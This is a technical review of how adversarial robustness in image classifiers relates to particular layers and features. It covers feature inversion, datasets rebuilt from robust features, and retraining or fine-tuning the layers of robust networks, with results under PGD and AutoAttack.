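The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the clean one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by only 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. The percentages for colour are large because the clean networks had few colour detectors. Clean ResNet-50, for example, had 127 among 3,904 channels. Between 10% and 15% of the channels in each architecture switched to detecting colours or textures, and the increases were often larger in the later layers. Robust channels were also a little more selective, responding to 22.4 concepts on average, compared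 with 26.1 for clean ones.

The two findings can both be true, because a unit can respond to larger structures without detecting complex objects. The robust AlexNet gained 40 sky detectors and 12 ceiling detectors and lost 30 dog detectors, and a sky is both larger and simpler than a dog. Both studies are therefore consistent with robust units responding to large, simple patterns. They would conflict only if the larger structures that Itazuri and colleagues saw were whole objects, and their images don't establish that. The recognisable units that Engstrom and colleagues found don't have to be object detectors either, since stripes are a texture.

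Robust networks have more texture detectors than clean networks but depend less on texture, and these two findings are harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of network on images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When the networks named one of the two objects, the robust ones chose the object that matched the outline about 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the clean ones.

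Chen and colleagues set each channel to zero in turn and counted how many of these answers changed. In the clean AlexNet, zeroing a texture channel changed almost twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones. In the robust AlexNet, the two effects were about equal. So a channel with a texture label can help recognise shapes. For example, one channel in the clean AlexNet was labelled "spiralled" but responded to clocks and car wheels, and zeroing it changed 18 shape-based answers and 22 texture-based ones.

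NetDissect labels units only with concepts from its own list, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding single lines and silhouettes. Without these concepts, a unit that responds to a broad curved outline gets the nearest available label, which may well be a texture. The fall in the number of object detectors is therefore better evidence than the rise in texture detectors, because the list already includes objects such as dogs and people.

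### Inverting the features

Feature visualisation concerns one unit at a time. Inversion uses the entire feature vector, to find out which images the network treats as equivalent. Engstrom and colleagues start from a source image x₁ and change it until its features match those of a target image x₂:

$$x_1' = x_1+\arg\min_{\delta}\;\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

Suppose the source is a photograph of a dog and the target is a photograph of a bird. With a clean network, the optimisation produces an image with nearly the same features as the bird, but it still looks like the dog. The image produced with a robust network looks like the bird, though it isn't an exact copy. The procedure also worked on the robust network when it started from noise, and even when the target belonged to a class missing from the training data.

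Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the image could move from the source and measured how close its features came to the target's. This measurement is more useful than the pictures for questions of transfer. On the clean network, a small change to the image was enough to bring its features close to the target's. On the robust network, the features stayed far from the target's until the limit was much larger than the ε = 3 used in training. A failed search doesn't prove that no nearby image exists, since a better optimiser might find one.

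An attack could defeat a clean front by giving images of two classes the same features, and inversion nearly does this at the last feature vector of a clean network. A new last layer on frozen clean features should therefore have little chance of being robust, however it is trained. The experiment inverted only the last feature vector, so splitting the network at an earlier layer could still work.

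*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) describes a faster way to turn features back into images, using a second network (a generator) trained for the task. But a generator learns what images usually look like, so it can fill in details that the features lack. Its output is then less reliable as evidence about the classifier, a drawback shared by the smoothing tricks.

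### Why a readable picture is weak evidence

A unit can have a clear visualisation and still be easy to attack. For example, a linear unit might have a weight of 1 on each of 100 pixels that form a curve, and weights of +0.05 and −0.05 in a fine checkerboard on 10,000 other pixels. Feature visualisation draws these weights, so the picture shows a bold curve on a speckled background with a twentieth of the curve's contrast. Most viewers would call the unit a curve detector.

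As before, an ℓ∞ attack can shift the response by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The curve contributes 100 to this sum and the speckle 500. If a photograph contains the curve, 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, the curve adds 10 to the unit's response. At ε = 8/255, the attack can lower the response by 18.8. Only 3.1 of this comes from the curve and the other 15.7 comes from the speckle, so the unit is fragile because of weights that are barely visible in its picture.

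Another problem is that real units are not linear, so a unit may behave differently near a visualised image than near an ordinary photograph. Visualisation ends far from any ordinary photograph, at an image where the unit's response is unusually high, while an attack starts at an ordinary photograph and stays close to it.

A picture of what a unit responds to also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. A unit may respond strongly to stripes while the next layer gives its output almost no weight, or while several other units supply the same information. Testing this requires removing the unit and checking whether the network's answers change, as Chen and colleagues did. They ran their tests on images without adversarial perturbations, so their results show which channels affect decisions about shape and texture, but not which ones keep the network correct under attack.

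### Rebuilding the training set from robust features

In a more demanding test, Ilyas and colleagues used inversion to check whether clean training would produce a robust network if the training images contained only the features that a robust network uses. The test transfers no weights between the networks, so any robustness the new network gains must come from the images.

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a robust ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5. For each training image x with label y, they then picked another training image at random and changed it over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make its features in the robust network match those of x. They labelled the result y. If x is a ship and the starting image is a frog, the rebuilt image should contain the robust features of the ship and whatever remains of the frog. These remains should be useless for classification because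 the starting images have no connection to the labels. This assumes that matching the robust features does not also add fragile ones, but Ilyas and colleagues had no direct way to ensure that.

Finally, they trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure using features from a clean network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
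|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Clean, images rebuilt from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Same, but starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Clean, images rebuilt from clean features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robust features kept over half of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at the smaller bound, even though its training included no attacks. The control had almost no robust accuracy, so rebuilding images does not create robustness by itself. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the old one.

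Part of the shortfall came from the difference between rebuilt and original images. At ε = 0.25, the new network had 77.33% robust accuracy on the rebuilt images it was trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on the original test images.

These bounds are small. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, seven times the smaller bound in the table. Ilyas and colleagues checked their result within that smaller bound using stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a different loss, and accuracy fell by no more than two points.

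### The rebuilt images under stronger attacks

Later tests at the usual ℓ∞ bound gave much worse results. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, rebuilt CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations. They trained four architectures on the rebuilt images and attacked the resulting models at ε = 8/255, first with twenty-step PGD and then with AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The last column gives results for the same architectures after adversarial training on the original images.

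| Architecture | Clean accuracy, rebuilt images | PGD, rebuilt images | AutoAttack, rebuilt images | AutoAttack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet-20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

Under PGD, the small network looked more robust than its adversarially trained counterpart, which had a robust accuracy of 31.49%. Under AutoAttack, the small network's robust accuracy was zero. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the gap between the two results to overconfidence. The networks trained on rebuilt images made nearly all their predictions with extreme confidence, and their gradients shrank towards zero on correctly classified images. Croce and Hein had already described this failure of PGD. This case is unusual because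 the training images alone caused the failure, without anyone adding a defence to the networks or rescaling their outputs.

This overturns the 2019 result at 8/255, but Tsilivis and colleagues changed the size of the perturbation as well as the attack. They report similar findings for the original ℓ2 dataset but limit their general claim to perturbations that are large enough, so some resistance to very small perturbations could be real.

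In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 at several sizes. They used 100-step PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class and found a steep decline.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
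| Clean, images rebuilt from robust features | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

At 3/255, the network trained on rebuilt images kept about half of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, much as in 2019. At 8/255 it kept almost none, even under PGD. All the robust accuracies in this table may be too high, because an attack that must produce one particular class is usually easier to resist than one that can produce any wrong class. The 42.2% especially needs checking with AutoAttack, given what happened to the networks of Tsilivis and colleagues.

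The rebuilt images contain useful information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on them by ordinary classification and by three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with original images. On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for images rebuilt from robust features and 0.307 for images rebuilt from clean features. But the networks trained without labels on the images rebuilt from robust features were hardly robust, and the ordinary classifier had little robustness under AutoAttack.

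Li and colleagues conclude that robust features in the data may not be enough and that a network can have weaknesses of its own. Crawford and colleagues tested that explanation. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights and checked whether a perturbation that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. A perturbation that did so had probably altered a feature that all of the networks had learned, while one that fooled only the original exploited a quirk of that network.

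For the network trained on rebuilt images, fewer than 10% of the successful perturbations at 8/255 left the copies' outputs nearly unchanged. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from fragile features that the networks share, which means that clean training again produced such features, even though the images were built to exclude them. The test relies on separately trained copies learning much the same features, which Crawford and colleagues acknowledge won't happen for every architecture and dataset.

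Crawford and colleagues also inverted the features of the network trained on rebuilt images. The results looked like the source images, as they do for a clean network, even though the network's training images had visibly resembled their target classes. They argue that a robust feature can be made up of many fragile ones, and that a dataset cannot ensure that a network combines them in the robust way. That would explain why training on rebuilt images does not transfer most of a robust network's resistance, and it makes copying the layers themselves a more direct test of transfer.

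## Retraining the last layers of a robust network on clean images

The simplest way to reuse robust layers is to freeze them in place and train new layers after them on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues did this in 2019, splitting a network at every depth. Later studies have extended their results and disputed some of them.

### Replacing more and more blocks

Shafahi and colleagues started with the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and a CIFAR-100 network that they had trained themselves with the same settings. Both are Wide-ResNets, deep convolutional networks made of blocks that add their output to their input. Shafahi and colleagues divided each network into 17 blocks. They gave the last block new random weights and trained it for 20,000 steps on clean images from the network's original training dataset, with the other 16 blocks frozen. They repeated this with the last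 two blocks, the last three, and so on up to the whole network.

Retraining the last one or two blocks on clean images did not reduce robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 46.06% and 46.43% under twenty-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 45.84% for the original robust network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 24.61% and 24.72%, compared with 22.76%. But when they retrained more blocks, robust accuracy dropped to about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, and then to nearly zero as they retrained still more.

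The small rise on CIFAR-10 means little, because the sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point. The rise on CIFAR-100 is larger, but a new classifier may be more confident than the old one, and higher confidence can weaken PGD.

Shafahi and colleagues concluded that a robust network's robustness comes mainly from its deep features. The sudden drop in robust accuracy supports this. If the early blocks had already removed the perturbation, robust accuracy would have stayed high no matter how many later blocks the researchers retrained. The early blocks were still robust when the network failed, so they cannot protect a network whose many later blocks are trained on clean images.

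### Why a new linear classifier can stay robust

The last layer is easy to analyse because it is linear. Let g(x) be the feature vector that the frozen layers produce for an image x, and let wᵢ be the new layer's weights for class i. When a perturbation δ changes the features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the logit for class i:

$$\left|\,w_i\cdot g(x+\delta)-w_i\cdot g(x)\,\right|\;\le\;\lVert w_i\rVert_2\;\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

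The first factor is the length of the weight vector, and the second is the distance the features move. If the frozen layers keep that distance small, the logits can change only a little, even though the new layer was trained only on clean images.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, extended this to the loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss L and a set of n images, the average increase under attack satisfies

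$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}\big[L(x_i+\delta)-L(x_i)\big]\;\le\;2\,\max_j\lVert w_j\rVert_2\;\cdot\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\rVert_2$$

The last factor, the average feature change under attack, needs no labels, so one can measure it on images from a new task before training a classifier for that task.

They also derived a test for single images. Suppose the network predicts class y, with a logit f_y. No permitted perturbation can change the prediction if, for every other class j,

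$$\max_{\delta}\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\;<\;\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2}$$

For example, if class y leads another class by 3 and their weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2, the attack must move the features by at least 1.5 to change the order of the two classes. If it can move them by only 1, it cannot change their order.

Nern and colleagues trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on the frozen features of a robust CIFAR-100 network and applied the test to it. The classifier had 42.2% robust accuracy, but only 13.4% of the test images met the condition. All of those were robust, as the theorem requires. The condition misses many other robust images because it assumes the attack can move the features in exactly the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive.

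Weight length also matters in practice. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights while training on the same frozen features, the longest weight vector shrank from 4.4 to 2.1 and the increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. Ordinary clean training has no such penalty and can lower the loss by lengthening the weights, so a robust feature extractor does not by itself guarantee a robust classifier.

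### A classifier can select the fragile features

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, questioned whether the 2019 result holds for other networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks against ℓ2 attacks of several sizes, froze everything except the linear classifier, and retrained that classifier from scratch on clean images from the same dataset. They then attacked each network with twenty-step PGD at the size used in its training. In the CIFAR-10 results, each cell gives the accuracy before and after retraining:

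| ℓ2 bound in training and test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34% → 88.78% | 68.30% → 67.16% |
| 1 | 80.14% → 82.53% | 51.44% → 46.77% |
| 2 | 64.43% → 72.23% | 33.38% → 20.36% |
| 3 | 59.25% → 67.69% | 22.85% → 8.71% |
| 4 | 46.54% → 56.48% | 16.26% → 4.87% |

At the smallest bound, retraining changed little, much as in 2019. At larger bounds, it improved clean accuracy but removed much of the robustness. Robustness fell less on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 trained with a bound of 3 gained 1.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.4 points of robust accuracy.

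Carletti and colleagues explain this by noting that the last feature vector of a robust network contains some useful but fragile information, which the original classifier mostly doesn't use and one trained on clean images does. Suppose that, on a typical image, feature A adds 1 to the correct class's lead and an attack can reduce that contribution by 0.2, while feature B adds 2 but an attack can reduce that by 3. A classifier that uses only A has a lead of 1 on clean images and at least 0.8 under attack. A classifier that weights both features equally has a lead of 3 on clean images, but an attack can reduce it to −0.2. Training on clean images favors the second classifier because its larger lead gives a lower loss.

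Carletti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leaves fragile features in the last layer because attacks early in training are too weak to be informative, so the network may settle on features that it later cannot use. Another possible reason is that once the classifier gives a feature zero weight, the feature no longer affects the adversarial loss, so training does nothing to remove it.

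Clean accuracy may help explain why the two studies differ. The networks that lost the most robustness had also lost a lot of clean accuracy during adversarial training, so fragile features could improve their new classifiers' accuracy the most. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still had 87.25% clean accuracy, close to that in the first row of the table. However, Carletti and colleagues varied the training bound and the test bound together, so their results do not show how much of the loss came from a worse choice of features and how much from larger attacks being harder to resist.

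### Frozen features on a new dataset

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the features stay robust on images from another dataset. They froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on clean images from the new dataset. For the ImageNet networks, they enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels and used a smaller bound of 5/255, because the robust ImageNet network could not withstand 8/255. The last two columns of the table give clean accuracy and robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD.

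| Source and new task | Bound | Clean source | Robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05%, 0.00% | 72.05%, 17.70% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66%, 0.00% | 41.59%, 11.63% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49%, 0.01% | 88.33%, 22.66% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84%, 0.05% | 68.88%, 15.21% |

In every case, the classifier was partly robust when the source network was robust, and not robust when the source was clean. But much of the robustness did not transfer. The frozen CIFAR-100 features gave less than two fifths of the 45.84% robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For the ImageNet comparison, Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which gave 82.00% clean accuracy and 53.11% robust accuracy at 5/255. The transferred network was 6.3 points better on clean images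 and 30.5 points worse under attack.

A more favourable comparison comes from splitting CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes. A robust network trained on one half reached 58.48% clean and 15.86% robust accuracy when transferred to the other half. With a new last layer for its original half, it reached 64.96% and 25.16%. Averaging the two halves gives 61.72% and 20.51%, close to the 59.87% and 22.76% of a network trained adversarially on all 100 classes. But choosing among 50 classes is easier than choosing among 100, so the average overstates how well the features transfer.

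With very few training images per class on CIFAR-100, retraining the last layers on frozen robust features gave higher clean and robust accuracy than either adversarial training from scratch or adversarial fine-tuning of the ImageNet network. With more images per class, adversarial fine-tuning was more robust, but it needed about three times as much computation.

The feature change that Nern and colleagues measured helps explain the incomplete transfer. Their robust ImageNet network had an average feature change of 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image (scene photographs), 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes). Linear classifiers on these features had robust accuracies of 85.3% on Intel Image, 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. So adversarial training makes a feature extractor stable on images like those it was trained on,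 but this stability may disappear on other images.

### How several clean-trained layers can amplify a small change

A back with several layers can magnify what remains of a perturbation. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, describe the effect with Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant Λ of a layer is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. If k layers h₁ to h_k follow the frozen front, then for two feature maps z and z′,

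$$\lVert h_k(\cdots h_1(z'))-h_k(\cdots h_1(z))\rVert_2\;\le\;\Lambda_k\cdots\Lambda_1\,\lVert z'-z\rVert_2$$

If each layer can at most double a difference, one layer can turn a difference of 0.1 into 0.2, and eight layers can turn it into 25.6. A real network may not reach these upper limits, but clean training does not penalise a layer for magnifying directions in which clean images hardly vary, and an attack can use those directions.

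Depth alone does not destroy robustness, though. Shafahi and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier on the frozen ImageNet features with a small network of several fully connected layers, and trained it on clean CIFAR-100 images. Under PGD, robustness seemed to improve as they added layers. Even networks with a clean source seemed to gain some robustness, reaching 6.61% robust accuracy with five hidden layers. They suspected that overconfidence was hiding the gradient, so they switched to the CW attack, whose loss compares logits directly and does not saturate. Robust accuracy with the clean source was then 0.00%, while the networks with a robust source stayed robust as they became deeper.

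The new layers in this experiment received the last feature vector, while the retrained blocks in the earlier experiment received feature maps from the middle of the network. Those maps probably still contain much of the fragile detail that the later robust blocks would have discarded. Blocks retrained on clean images can then learn fragile features from the maps, and can also magnify any change that remains in the robust features.

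Chen, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the last blocks of a robust CIFAR-100 Wide-ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked the resulting networks with 100-step PGD at 8/255. Clean accuracy kept rising as they fine-tuned more blocks. Robust accuracy rose at first, because the network classified more clean images correctly, and then fell until it was negligible.

They proposed two changes to preserve more of the robustness. The first adds a penalty to the source network's adversarial training, based on the distance between the features of a clean image and those of its attacked version, measured at the output of the last layer to be frozen. The second changes the clean fine-tuning by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch any input, and multiplying the result by a constant below 1. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

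| Blocks fine-tuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | With limited weights | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.22%, 25.23% | 83.72%, 26.29% | 85.51%, 28.47% |
| 6 | 86.92%, 25.38% | 86.87%, 27.95% | 87.79%, 30.94% |
| 8 | 90.82%, 18.54% | 90.92%, 29.97% | 91.30%, 29.34% |

Limiting the weights helped most when eight blocks were fine-tuned, raising robust accuracy by 11.4 points without reducing clean accuracy. This would be expected if amplification were a major cause of the lost robustness. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these networks also contain batch normalisation, which divides activations by their typical spread and can restore some of the amplification. When eight blocks were fine-tuned in the ordinary way, freezing all batch normalisation parameters in the front and only the scaling parameters in the back also raised robust accuracy, from 14.36% to 18.54%.

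Even ordinary fine-tuning preserved much more robustness here than in the 2019 experiment, where retraining many of the later blocks left almost no robustness. This is probably mainly because Shafahi and colleagues erased the blocks before retraining them, while Chen, Hu and colleagues started from the robust weights, so their later layers could keep much of what they had learned in adversarial training. The two experiments also used different target datasets, and neither study isolates the cause.

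### Fine-tuning the whole network

If every layer can change, clean training can remove robustness by strengthening fragile features in whichever layer computes them. Nern and colleagues measured this effect by transferring their robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10. With frozen features, the network had 70.9% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy. After full fine-tuning on clean images, it had 94.2% clean accuracy and 3.9% robust accuracy.

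Shafahi and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty on feature drift, adapted from a method for teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones. Let θ be the weights of the feature extractor during fine-tuning, θ* its original robust weights, and w the weights of the new last layer. Training then minimises

$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L(w,\theta;x,y)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert g_\theta(x)-g_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert_2$$

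The first term is the clean classification loss. The second grows as the last feature vector moves away from the robust network's vector for the same image. A very large λ keeps the features close to the originals, while setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. Only the last layer changes during the first half of training, so that its random initial weights do not disturb the features.

Chen, Hu and colleagues later repeated the experiment with their own source network and a longer attack. Both studies transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, and each cell gives clean and then robust accuracy:

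| λ | Shafahi and colleagues, PGD with 20 steps | Chen, Hu and colleagues, PGD with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.39%, 18.62% | 74.87%, 17.59% |
| 0.01 | 77.73%, 17.55% | 81.45%, 16.67% |
| 0.005 | 79.35%, 17.61% | 84.86%, 8.59% |
| 0.001 | 86.15%, 4.70% | 89.87%, 0.22% |

With completely frozen features, Shafahi and colleagues got 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy. Using λ = 0.005 raised clean accuracy by 7.3 points with almost no loss of robustness. The repeat experiment shows a similar trade-off, but robustness collapses at a somewhat larger λ.

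The penalty compares features only on clean images, so it does not directly require them to be stable under attack. In principle, a network could match the robust features on every training image and still be fragile between those images. The penalty probably works because fine-tuning starts from robust weights and a strong penalty discourages large changes to them. This may also be why freezing the early blocks worked better. In the experiments of Chen, Hu and colleagues, fine-tuning only the last six blocks gave 86.92% clean and 25.38% robust accuracy. Both figures are higher than those for any penalty setting in their table with clean accuracy up to 84.86%, and the robust accuracy is far higher than that of the one setting with higher clean accuracy.

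Shafahi and colleagues also applied the penalty when fine-tuning the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images. With λ = 0.00005, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.71%. Robust accuracy rose from 22.76% to 23.44% under PGD but fell from 23.16% to 22.94% under CW. A small gain in clean accuracy therefore seems possible with almost no loss of robustness.

Full fine-tuning on clean images does not always reduce robustness. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned their robust ImageNet network, robust accuracy reached 38.4% on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 15.8% and 0% when they trained only a linear classifier. The frozen features were very unstable on these enlarged images, so fine-tuning had little robustness to lose and could adapt the network to the new kind of image. On Intel Image, where the features were already fairly stable, robust accuracy hardly changed.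 The results may somewhat overstate the fine-tuned networks' robustness if clean training made the networks overconfident.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found a similar loss after removing parts of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and fine-tuning the rest. Robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy whether the fine-tuning used clean or adversarial images, so clean images cannot be the only cause.

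Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, measured robustness throughout the fine-tuning of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They compared seven fine-tuning methods that change different parts of the network. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, several of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Chen, Hu and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall as they fine-tuned more blocks. But this transformer had been pretrained on clean images and the perturbation bound was only 1/255, so the experiment shows the loss of a weak, incidental robustness.

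Retraining only the linear classifier seems to change robustness less. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared networks pre-trained with various methods, some without labels, and found that a network's vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicted its vulnerability after a new linear classifier was trained on another task.

Some researchers now try to avoid changing the large network at all. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) puts a trained robust preprocessor in front of it. This is justified by a bound much like that of Nern and colleagues, which limits the adversarial loss on a new task to a combination of the clean loss and a term for how much an attack changes an image's features. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) instead aims to tune a feature extractor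 once so that it stays robust on every later task without losing clean accuracy. According to the paper, most existing defences still need separate tuning for each task.

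## Retraining only the early or only the late layers: Siddiqui and Breuel

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained the last layers of a robust network on clean images and tried three other ways to mix clean and adversarial training. In one, they kept the early layers of a clean network and trained only the later layers against attacks, but this failed. If it had worked, researchers could have computed the early layers' features once and studied robustness on the stored features. Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that most of a network's vulnerability is in its early layers.

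### Six modules and four settings

Siddiqui and Breuel used VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, dividing each into six modules at the points where the feature maps shrink. They first trained a whole network, either on clean images or adversarially. Then they chose a boundary between modules, erased the weights on one side of it, and retrained that side using the other method while the rest of the network stayed frozen.

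On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels), Siddiqui and Breuel used a training attack with seven PGD steps of 2/255 and a bound of ε = 8/255. During adversarial retraining, they added clean images to each batch to protect clean accuracy. On ImageNet, they tested only ResNet-50. The training attack there took a single gradient step from a random start with ε = 4/255, and the adversarial retraining used no clean images. The evaluation attack was PGD with 200 steps and one restart.

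The paper gives its accuracies as graphs without tabulating them, so its results are patterns more than numbers. On CIFAR-10 they were as follows:

| Starting network | Part retrained | Retraining images | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Before the cut | Attacked and clean | Robust accuracy levels off once the part includes the first three modules |
| Clean | After the cut | Attacked and clean | Not robust if the early modules stay clean |
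| Robust | Before the cut | Clean | Robustness disappears once the part includes the first two modules |
| Robust | After the cut | Clean | Robust as long as the early modules stay frozen |

In the third setting, clean accuracy hardly changed. The four remaining modules were all adversarially trained, but they gave no useful protection against the fragile features from the retrained early layers.

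Results on Imagenette were similar, but the later modules mattered more. Siddiqui and Breuel attribute this to the larger images, in which an object covers more pixels and a unit must combine information from a wider area to recognise it. On ImageNet, the third, fourth and fifth modules also had a large effect, but robustness was still poor when the first two were left out of the adversarial retraining.

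### Single layers, combinations and resets

A module can contain many layers, so Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, splitting the network after each layer in turn. Adding the first layer to the adversarially retrained part gave the largest gain, and the gains flattened out after the seventh. No single layer accounted for most of the robustness. This fits the earlier attempts to smooth a clean network's first-layer filters, which recovered only a small part of the robustness that adversarial training achieves.

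Cutting the network at a single point always retrains neighbouring modules, and some other selection, such as the second and the fifth, might work better. Siddiqui and Breuel trained the possible combinations of six modules on ResNet-18, of which there are 64, counting none and all. For each module, they compared the median accuracy of the networks with and without it in the adversarial training. Median robust accuracy fell whenever an early module was left out. They conclude that no special combination of early and late modules is robust, but the medians can't establish that, because each covers 32 networks and one unusually good combination would barely affect it. The best accuracy among the networks without adversarially trained early modules would have been a better test.

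Siddiqui and Breuel also used a test that Zhang, Bengio and Singer devised in 2019 for clean accuracy, which resets a layer of a trained network without any retraining. Resetting early layers of clean networks tended to raise robust accuracy, which Siddiqui and Breuel count as further evidence against those layers. This evidence is weak because a clean network starts with almost no robust accuracy, so damage can hardly lower it. Even a useless network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has 10% robust accuracy under any attack. The robust ResNet-50 was more sensitive than the clean one to resets of its early layers, which at least suggests that its later layers depend closely on what the early layers learned in adversarial training. On ImageNet, resets did so much damage that Siddiqui and Breuel call the results harder to interpret.

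### Is early retraining "necessary and sufficient"?

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that adversarially retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness. They support necessity and sufficiency with different evidence, so the two claims should be judged separately.

The evidence that robustness requires stable early layers comes from networks with clean early modules, either kept from clean training or newly retrained, which PGD defeated. Siddiqui and Breuel didn't use AutoAttack, but that doesn't weaken this result, since a stronger attack could only lower these networks' accuracy further. The evidence is good for the architectures they tested on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. It doesn't rule out other ways of making early layers stable, because they tried only adversarial training.

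The evidence for sufficiency comes from networks that withstood PGD, some of which might not withstand AutoAttack. Siddiqui and Breuel acknowledge that stronger attacks exist but argue that only the relative susceptibility of the layers matters. The results of Tsilivis and colleagues on rebuilt images undermine this defence because they showed that PGD overstates some networks' robustness considerably more than others'.

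The result in the fourth setting is the most doubtful. The late layers of a robust network are retrained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 300 epochs (passes through the training set), long enough to produce very confident predictions that give PGD no gradient to follow. Running PGD for 200 steps instead of 20 doesn't help if the gradient is zero. Shafahi and colleagues lost nearly all robust accuracy when they retrained more than a few of the last blocks in this way, so the two papers seem to disagree. Their different architectures and cuts may explain this, but AutoAttack would be the obvious check.

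The first setting is safer because the training included the attack. However, the early part contains three of the network's six modules, and they were trained with one particular set of frozen late layers. The experiment suggests that these modules can learn to protect those late layers, but it doesn't show whether they would protect different ones.

Siddiqui and Breuel acknowledge that the early modules are not sufficient on ImageNet. They attribute this to most of the network's parameters being in the later modules. That cannot fully explain the result, because the ResNet-50 had the same architecture on all three datasets and the early modules were sufficient on CIFAR-10. Perhaps a small number of parameters can learn robust features for ten classes but not for a thousand.

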